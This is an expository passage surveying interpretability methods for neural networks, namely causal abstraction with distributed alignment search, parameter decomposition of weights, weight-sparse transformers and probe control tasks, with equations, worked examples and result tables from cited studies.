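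Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The alignment map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating its activations must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. This must hold for every intervention that ω can translate, so it is much stricter than requiring the network and the algorithm to give the same answers.

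To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose results the algorithm predicts. For example, the base input might be (A, A, B, C), where the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is false. The source input might be (D, E, F, F), where the left pair doesn't match. If the algorithm is given the source's left-pair value while it processes the base, it compares false with false and returns true. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by replacing the activations assigned to the left pair with those from the source. The network must then output true as well.

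The right answer is false for both original inputs, so the network can't pass this test by keeping the base's answer or copying the source's.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that turn out as the algorithm predicts:

IIA = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps tested

With two possible answers, chance gives a score of about 0.5. A score of 1 means the network and the algorithm agree on every swap tested, although other algorithms may fit equally well.

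### Separate neurons or rotated subspaces

The simplest alignment maps give each variable its own set of neurons. For example, if the objects are numbers, a hand-built network could use two neurons for the left pair, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). Both are zero exactly when the pair matches, so the map only has to check whether both are zero.

A trained network may spread each variable over several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1:

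h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = true if h1 + h2 > 1.8

The network is right on all four possible inputs. Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1. Replacing the base's p with the source's should change the answer from false to true, but swapping h1 doesn't do this:

| What the researcher swaps | h1 and h2 afterwards | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron h1 | 0.60 and 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
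| First coordinate after rotation | 0.60 and 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The swap fails because the weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. If we rotate the activations back, the first coordinate is p and the second is q. We can then swap the first coordinate, restore the original rotation and let the network finish, and the output is true. Each variable therefore has its own direction but not its own neuron. This network has no nonlinear function, so nothing in it makes the neurons' axes special. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same is true of trained networks.

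### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Start with any rotation of the layer's activations, and assign k of the rotated coordinates to the variable.
3. For many pairs of base and source inputs, swap those coordinates, undo the rotation and let the network finish.
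4. Compare the outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure IIA on swaps that played no part in the training.

If the columns of R are the k chosen directions, each swap changes the base's activations to

h(new) = h(base) + R(Rᵀh(source) − Rᵀh(base))

This intervention replaces the part of the activations that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns the number of dimensions, k, so researchers don't have to search for it by hand.

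Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied DAS to small three-layer networks that solved the hierarchical equality task perfectly. The table gives the IIA for the algorithm with both the left-pair and right-pair variables:

| Alignment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 neurons per layer, 8 dimensions per variable | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 32 neurons per layer, 2 dimensions per variable | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
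| Best groups of neurons in a brute-force search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons closest to the learned subspaces | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The first layer seems to hold both relations, spread across neurons. The later layers have probably begun to combine them into the answer, which would explain why swapping one of them no longer works. An algorithm that stored the identity of the first object scored close to chance in every layer. A search for that object's identity inside the left-pair subspace also scored at chance, which suggests that the subspace holds the relation and not the objects.

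These scores are the best of three runs and come from the same swaps that trained the rotation, so they partly measure how well the search can fit its data. To check for this, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks, where it could not raise IIA in small networks but could when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. Researchers dispute whether a swap can succeed by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

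A second experiment by Geiger and colleagues shows that even a perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace represents. They used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another, such as whether a man in a taxi must be in a car. An algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second had an IIA of 1. But when they split up the subspace for the implication variable, they could recover the identities of the words almost perfectly. The subspace stored both "taxi" and "car", and replacing both words with those from another input also replaces the relation between them.

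### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to find out how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "What is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, so the model might count around that circle. Or it might treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

They first looked for the month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, they took the month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April", which should make the model say "December". At the last token, swapping either the month or the number to add gave an IIA above 95% just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, the IIA for the month was about 80 points lower, while the IIA for the answer was close to 100%. Separate searches on weekdays, hours and ordinary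 addition gave much the same pattern. The model therefore combines the two inputs in the layer 18 MLP.

Patching the answer's subspace from one task to another tested the two hypotheses. If the model adds ordinary numbers, a patch from "six months after August" into an addition problem should make it output 14. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and it never named a month. Patches from questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both questions is "September". This would be hard to explain if the model had counted around a circle of twelve. Patches from addition into questions about months, weekdays or hours gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

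The patches also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. On month questions that it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", 63% of patches showed that it had computed the right sum (30 in this case). It had apparently failed to convert the sum into a month.

The researchers then used the subspaces to find 28 neurons in layer 18 that write strongly to them. Zeroing these neurons cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP cut it only to 86%. Looking for a variable in a subspace can therefore help find the neurons that compute it. But the study covers only one model and one kind of question, and it does not explain how the model converts 14 to February.

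DAS does not always find the variable that researchers propose, so using it is at least a test of their hypothesis. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the digit carried between columns in four-digit problems. The researchers chose pairs in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. In two versions of a model, the best subspaces produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of new cases. The models may store the carry elsewhere or in a form that a rotation can't isolate, or they may not use a carry at all.

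### Algorithms that fit some of the time

Most scores fall between chance and 1 and are hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute "(a and b) or c", with each part true half the time. A subspace at one place in layer 7 matched the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78, but the swaps worked mainly on inputs where "a and b" was false. On those inputs the answer is c, which suggests that the subspace held c rather than a rough version of the answer.

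The score fits this explanation. Suppose a subspace holds only c, and we test it as if it held the answer. A swap then fails only when the source's c is false and "a and b" differs between the two inputs. The first condition holds half the time and the second 37.5% of the time, so the expected IIA is 1 − 0.5 × 0.375, or about 0.81.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) propose using different algorithms to describe a neural network on different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z. Up to layer 4 they could find each number separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. Between those layers, no single candidate algorithm, such as "add x and y first", worked for every input. A combined algorithm might add x and y first when x is at most 3, and y and z first when x is between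 4 and 6.

Any inputs left over go to a trivial algorithm that computes the total in one step. It always fits, because it makes no claim about what happens along the way. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure how much a combined algorithm claims:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm / all inputs)

To build the combination, they swap every pair of inputs in both directions under each candidate. For each candidate, a greedy search then looks for the largest group of inputs whose average IIA meets a chosen threshold. The candidate with the largest group is assigned those inputs, and the search repeats on the rest.

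In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single candidate explained more than about half the inputs when the required IIA was 1. One combination explained 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was 0.8, every candidate explained all the inputs, alone or combined.

Adding candidates always makes it easier to fit the data, and a grouping based on which swaps succeeded may do little more than record those successes. Li and colleagues deal with this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. They gave Gemma-2-2B ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled the cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the right name by the position of its statement. Only 24% of pairs of inputs behaved as predicted in both directions, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one. When they used a classifier based on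 SAE features to pick out the inputs where the hypothesis should work, IIA reached 98% on new inputs. So the position hypothesis is right for statements near the ends of the list, but the ones in the middle need another explanation.

High scores within a group can also be weak evidence that a subspace holds a variable. In Llama 3.1 8B, Li and colleagues tested a subspace that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was only 14.3% on new cases, but about 98% within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, where swapping the language between two cities should change nothing. They conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

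### Implementing a computation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that implementing a computation means having a mapping of this kind. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, possibly after a translation such as a rotation. They reason that explaining behaviour means knowing what would change it, and that a correct mapping lets us answer every "what if" question that can be posed in terms of the algorithm.

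They apply the same idea to representation. A state that represents a property must carry information that the system uses, and it must also be able to misrepresent that property. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say it misrepresents the pair. But an algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network has made no error. To call it an error, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well, and the mapping gives us no reason to do so.

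The most serious objection is that the definition is far too broad. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted alignment maps can fit any algorithm to any network. Geiger, Harding and Icard themselves give a simple example. One unit computes whether the left pair matches, another computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies the second unit. No unit computes whether the right pair matches, but if we define a right-pair variable as "the two units agree", the usual algorithm fits exactly. Most people would say this circuit doesn't use that algorithm, since its output ignores the left-pair unit.

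Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping still shows how to control the circuit. They think people resist this conclusion because the algorithm explains the circuit poorly. A good explanation should also predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, which requires the mapping to follow how the system works. For example, a network that learns to compare arrows should store the result in the same subspace it uses for shapes. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

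This reply saves the definition, but if every network implements every algorithm, we learn nothing from finding that a network implements a particular one. The evidence has to come from how simple the map is and how well it works on new cases. Restricting maps to rotations avoids the problem only by assuming that networks store information linearly, and Geiger, Harding and Icard note that some small recurrent networks don't. Judged by prediction, the results on months are more convincing than the perfect scores on hierarchical equality. Although Feucht and colleagues trained their subspaces on each task separately, the addition hypothesis still predicted much of what happened when they patched from one task to another.

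## The case for parts of the weights

A subspace can show where a model keeps a variable, but not how the model computes it. When Llama converts 14 into February, for example, some of its weights must carry out the conversion. Everything a network learns in training ends up in its weights, so some researchers argue that the weights need decomposing. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make this case by contrasting activations, which are the results of computations, with weights, which help to carry them out.

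It is not obvious how to divide a network's weights into parts. They can be divided by head or neuron, but a single mechanism might use a little of several heads at once. Parameter decomposition therefore learns how to divide them, much as an SAE learns directions. Unlike a transcoder, it keeps the network's original architecture. Its parts add up to the original weights, and any combination of them is a possible set of weights for the same network.

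### Dividing a matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ

Every U and V is a list of numbers, and each product UVᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. When a part acts on activations x, the result is

(U_c V_cᵀ) x = U_c (V_c · x)

The part measures how strongly x points along V_c, then outputs U_c scaled by that amount. If we split an MLP's output matrix by columns, we get one such part for each neuron. Training can instead find a V_c that combines several neurons. Training can also use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which may be necessary if the network relies on superposition.

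Infinitely many sums like this produce the same matrix, so we learn nothing about the network from the sum alone. The method narrows the choice by requiring that only a few parts matter on each input.

### Removing parts in any combination

A second network, called the causal importance function, gives each part a number g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. If g is 1, the model needs the part there. If g is 0, removing the part should make no difference. To check this, the method multiplies each part by a mask:

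m = g + (1 − g) r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1

A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training penalises any difference between the masked model's predictions and the original model's. It also penalises high values of g, so that few parts count as needed.

It would be easier to remove all the unneeded parts together and check that the output stays the same, but parts that cancel each other out would pass this test. Suppose part A adds 3 to a token's logit, part B subtracts 3, and the rest of the network contributes 2:

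| Parts left in place | Logit |
|---|---|
| A, B and the rest | 2 |
| The rest only | 2 |
| A and the rest | 5 |
| B and the rest | −1 |

Removing parts A and B of the weights together changes nothing, but removing either one alone does. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count parts as unneeded only if they can be removed in any combination, so A and B both count as needed.

The rule also excludes decompositions that are only lookup tables. A decomposition could contain a separate part for every training text, each designed to produce the right output for that text alone. It would reproduce the model perfectly if only the needed part were left on, but it would have no relation to how the network works. It fails under the stricter rule because switching on some of the other parts ruins the output.

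Nobody can test every combination, so the method samples them with random masks, which can miss the worst cases. Suppose 50 of 100 supposedly unneeded parts each add 0.1 to a logit and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically shift the logit by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 negative parts raises it by 5. The method therefore also uses adversarial masks, which an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible.

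This test can be too strict. If those 100 small contributions are just noise from superposition, the network hardly uses the parts, but the worst case makes them look essential. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues have the optimiser find one set of masks for a whole batch of texts, so that it cannot exploit the noise in any single text. They say they do not know how much robustness is enough.

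### How the method developed

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) trace the approach to attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced in 2025. That method estimated each part's effect to decide which parts the network needed for a given input. Each part could include weights from anywhere in the network, so storing one took as much memory as storing the network itself.

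Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, greatly reduced the computing resources needed to find the parts by restricting each one to a rank-one piece of a single matrix. It also introduced the random masks. Researchers used it mostly on toy models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model's decomposition without adversarial masks, an optimiser could still find masks that did far more damage than random ones.

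Their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds the worst-case masks and a penalty on parts that do several jobs. If the model needs a part at n positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

n · log₂(1 + n)

The penalty is about 4,480 for a part needed at 500 positions, but about 3,990 in total for two parts needed at 250 positions each. This favors splitting a part whose two jobs occur in different places. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs that some parts had this problem, doing one job when V · x was positive and an unrelated one when it was negative.

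### A language model in ten thousand parts

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They gave its 24 matrices a total of 38,912 possible parts, and training used 9,972 of these. On average, the model needed 205 parts at each position in the text, about 2% of the 9,972.

How well the parts reproduce the model depends on what is left switched on. The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss:

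| What is left on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows that the needed parts alone perform no better than the original model did early in its training, even though the losses look similar. Other methods also lose a lot of performance. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE that replaced one layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10% by the same measure, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

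Adversarial masks are a bigger problem. The KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. By 160 steps, the masked model assigns almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a researcher is unlikely to remove one of these combinations by chance. That is a reasonable defence of using the parts for editing, but a weaker defence of the claim that they are the network's real mechanisms, because that claim depends on the unneeded parts being removable.

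A set of parts that is only partly robust to adversarial masks can still correct a misleading explanation. Given "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 55% to ">". Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of 14 parts that makes this prediction when all the others are off but fails completely under adversarial masks. They then tested a larger set, chosen using adversarial masks, by removing its attention outputs in the second layer. With all the other parts off, the probability of ">" stayed near 100%, which suggested that those outputs did not matter. With adversarial masks, it fell to 2%. Removing the same outputs from the original model cut the probability to 1.5%, which confirmed the adversarial result.

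### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their parts with transcoder features by replacing all four of the model's MLPs and measuring how much the loss rose. For a given number of active units, the loss rose less with the parts than with either per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. This was true whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP or the total number of weights in use.

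The comparison favoured the parts because they were trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output as well, the parts no longer had a clear advantage.

The decomposition still had a smaller advantage over transcoders. A transcoder can receive either the original activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders, and it should do about equally well on both if it computes what the MLP computes. But transcoders trained on one kind of input tended to do worse when tested on the other, while the decomposition was less sensitive to the choice of input.

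The parts were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, but only when the researchers ignored values of g below 0.1. They justify this cut-off by noting that the parts below it contribute almost nothing to the model's performance. To test interpretability, they showed a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out.

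The methods differ more clearly in feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrow features. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the figure of 9,972). The transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features they were given. We would expect a stable number if the network had a definite set of parts, but stability does not show that the method found the right ones.

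### Attention computations that span heads

Circuit researchers usually treat an attention head as a single unit. Parameter decomposition divides the query and key matrices of all the heads in a layer together, so one part can contribute to several heads. For head h, leaving out the scaling and the adjustment for distance between tokens, the attention score becomes

score = sum over all pairs (c, c′) of (x(d) · V_c) (U_c^h · U_c′^h) (V_c′ · x(s))

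where c is a query part, c′ is a key part, and U^h is the section of U that belongs to head h. The middle term gives the strength of the interaction between the two parts in that head.

One head in the model's second layer looks like an ordinary previous token head, putting about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But the query part and key part most involved in this behaviour also interact strongly in other heads, especially over short distances. Removing that query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had been attending to them, while removing any other query part made no visible difference.

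The same query part also works with a key part that responds to punctuation, line breaks and brackets. Together they direct attention to recent boundaries in the text, over distances that vary between heads. One head can therefore contribute to two behaviours, each of which can involve several heads.

Another query part responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but the model needs it mostly when "it" or "there" comes earlier. This query part interacts with one key part that detects "it" and another that responds most strongly to "there". These interactions occur almost entirely in two of the six heads. The mechanism is crude because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

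The method lets every part cover all the heads, so a part having weights in every head is only weak evidence that the computation spans them. Removing the part is a better test. There are also weak signs that the heads copy different information from the previous token, which would explain why several of them attend to it.

### Rewriting a part by hand

If a part reads one direction and writes another, a researcher should be able to change what it does by replacing U. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on one of six parts they found in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced the part's U with a multiple of the direction that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

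Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that learns a small change to a matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit on the text around emoticons, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. They say they chose emoticons because the model had parts devoted to them. The edit shows that they understood this part well enough to change its function on purpose, but LoRA is the better tool when there are enough examples.

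### Decomposing one task at a time

The model has 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but decomposing it still took a lot of compute. Based on its published dimensions, the causal importance function alone has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model.

In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed a version that needs less compute because it decomposes only the mechanisms used on a chosen set of texts. It trains on those texts and ordinary text together. On the chosen texts, the optimiser can remove the remainder Δ, so the parts have to reproduce the model's output without it. On ordinary text, the remainder stays on and accounts for the mechanisms not used on the chosen texts. Without the ordinary text, the parts can reproduce the model's output on the chosen texts while having arbitrary effects elsewhere.

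They used this method to find the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. With only those parts, the model behaved much as before on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original), but it did badly on every other language tested (a divergence of 2 or more) and mostly predicted "the" on English text.

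The researchers then applied the method to a 12-layer model and two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". It found 248 parts. Removing the parts specific to one line stopped the model from predicting that line's ending, with almost no effect on other text. In a harder test, the researchers swapped the U directions of the parts specific to each line. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions elsewhere barely changed.

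Nothing in the training encouraged parts that could be swapped in this way, and the researchers tried only the two pairs they report, so the swap is better evidence than removal alone. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect broader knowledge to be harder to edit. They also warn that if a model has a backup mechanism for a task, the decomposition may find one mechanism and leave the other in the remainder.

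### Linking parts to features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, took a different route to larger models in September 2026. They argue that it is hard to learn the parts of an early matrix from the model's final output, because the training signal has to pass back through every later layer. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix:

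ŷ = sum over c of g_c (V_c · x) U_c

loss = ‖Wx − ŷ‖² + the error in rebuilding the residual stream

An encoder like the one in an SAE now determines the importance g_c, replacing the separate judgement about what the model needs. It finds a small set of active features, and part c is on exactly when feature c is active. The same features must also reconstruct the residual stream, so each part has a matching feature that helps to explain it.

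Cao and colleagues tested the method on one matrix in each of three models, using the same kind of odd-one-out test. Guessing would give a score of 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported decomposition | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder-style decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial decomposition | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

In Qwen-3-8B, removing the parts with the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature produced a change 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as removing random parts did. For adversarial decomposition, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random.

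These results suggest the method is practical for larger models, but the Qwen result covers only one attention matrix in layer 17. The adversarial method may also have been at a disadvantage, since Bushnaq and colleagues say its settings usually need adjusting for each new model.

Cao and colleagues also dropped two attractive requirements of the adversarial method, that the parts add up to the original weights and that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, because including them had mixed or negative effects on the scores. Without those requirements, the parts can cancel each other out. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so the approach may share the transcoder's weakness of reaching the right output by the wrong mechanism.

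They did decompose one whole model, GPT-2 small, into 442,368 parts, and used it to look for the indirect object circuit. To find out which parts work together, they multiplied two numbers:

interaction = (average contribution of part 1 when part 2 is on) × (U₁ · V₂)

The second number measures how closely the direction that part 1 writes matches the direction that part 2 reads. One induction head has a query part that responds to names and a key part that responds to the tokens after names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. Removing a different pair had the same effect in an S-inhibition head, a type of head that steers the model away from the repeated name.

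Cao and colleagues already knew which heads to examine and what those heads did, so this is a check on the method rather than a discovery. The match was also incomplete, because one part represented "a token after a name" while the circuit needs "the token after John". In a more exploratory example, they found a part in an MLP that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox and feeds another part that responds to news in general.

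### Training models with readable weights

Researchers can train a model to have weights that are easier to read, rather than untangling them after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by setting most weights to zero after each training step, keeping only the largest in every matrix. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore connect to only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

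The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else mean-ablated. At equal loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has nine connections:

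1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the current position.
3. The copied signal promotes the matching mark.

A circuit for closing brackets led to a testable prediction. To decide whether a list is nested, the model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat.

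Gao and colleagues found that the complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence for their approach, because the circuit predicted a failure that they had not used to find the circuit.

The drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. In a forum comment titled *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them calls having to train a new model a downside that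 they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

### Circuits that pruning can create

A small circuit is useful only if the original model uses it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result. He then used the same pruning method, with zero ablation instead of mean ablation, to look for a circuit that should not exist, one that continues a sentence with "when" if it contains a girl's name and "is" if it contains a boy's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes.

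Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. In every sentence used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on this shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that nearly always failed on same-gender sentences.

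Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training is a mistake. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition commented on his post that the ablated nodes may cancel one another out, and recommended random or adversarial ablation instead. Drori's results weaken the claim that sparse circuits are 16 times smaller, since that figure depends on pruning. They cast much less doubt on the bracket result, because Gao and colleagues confirmed it in the unpruned model.

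### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by testing one weight at a time on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

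To test the rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and measured recovery, the share of the lost performance that came back. They also did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply. The score was

score = the smaller of (recovery) and (1 − recovery under the reverse rule)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces the rise to 0.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the rise to 0.0095, recovery under the reverse rule is 0.05. The score is then 0.9. The researchers counted a weight as explained if its score was at least 0.75 and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

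The next table shows the share of nonzero weights with an explanation. The last column counts only weights whose scores held up reliably across ten further samples of text:

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

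Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training data. Single weights are clearly easier to explain in the sparse one, but most still have no reliable explanation. The results were better for the weights that mattered most, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models passed the stricter test.

Some of the successful rules were more precise than a description of a whole neuron would be. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and several of its nine input weights have different roles, such as detecting numbers with one, two or three digits. But these rules describe only when a weight matters and leave out what it computes. They were also limited to nearby tokens, so the test would miss a weight that depends on meaning or on something much earlier in the text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their figures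 as a lower bound.

### From sparse models back to dense ones

Readable sparse models would be more useful if they could help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. During training, they also ran inputs through combined models that switch from one to the other partway through the layers, and penalised any difference from the dense model's output.

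In the sparse model, they found the signal for the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. They then used the bridges to translate that change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

Both experiments used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They do not expect to use this method to explain everything a frontier model does, because that would take too much compute. Like Vigouroux and Sharkey, they suggest explaining less, for instance by training a sparse model and its bridges only on texts that involve deception or refusal.

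## Does the network use the information that can be read from a component?

Gao and colleagues could switch which quotation mark a model produced when they changed the signal they had read from it, which is good evidence that the model used the signal. Many claims about components rest on weaker evidence. A researcher finds that a classifier can predict some property from a component's activations, and concludes that the component represents the property. This inference is risky because the network may not use the information that the classifier reads. In the two-unit network described earlier, a probe could read x2 perfectly from a unit that the output ignored. Experiments on real models have also found components with readable information that the model doesn't use.

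### What a probe measures

Training a probe leaves the model's own weights fixed. A linear probe for parts of speech computes a score for each label that a word could have,

scores = A h + b

where h is the list of activations and training sets A and b. Some researchers use a small MLP instead, because it can also find information that does not lie along a direction.

A more powerful probe makes a high score harder to interpret. If the activations preserve which word the model read, a large enough probe can simply memorise the part of speech of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only word by word. They then defined

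selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, were:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The control scores distinguish three probes that otherwise look equally good, and they also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the input word is easier to identify from the first layer.

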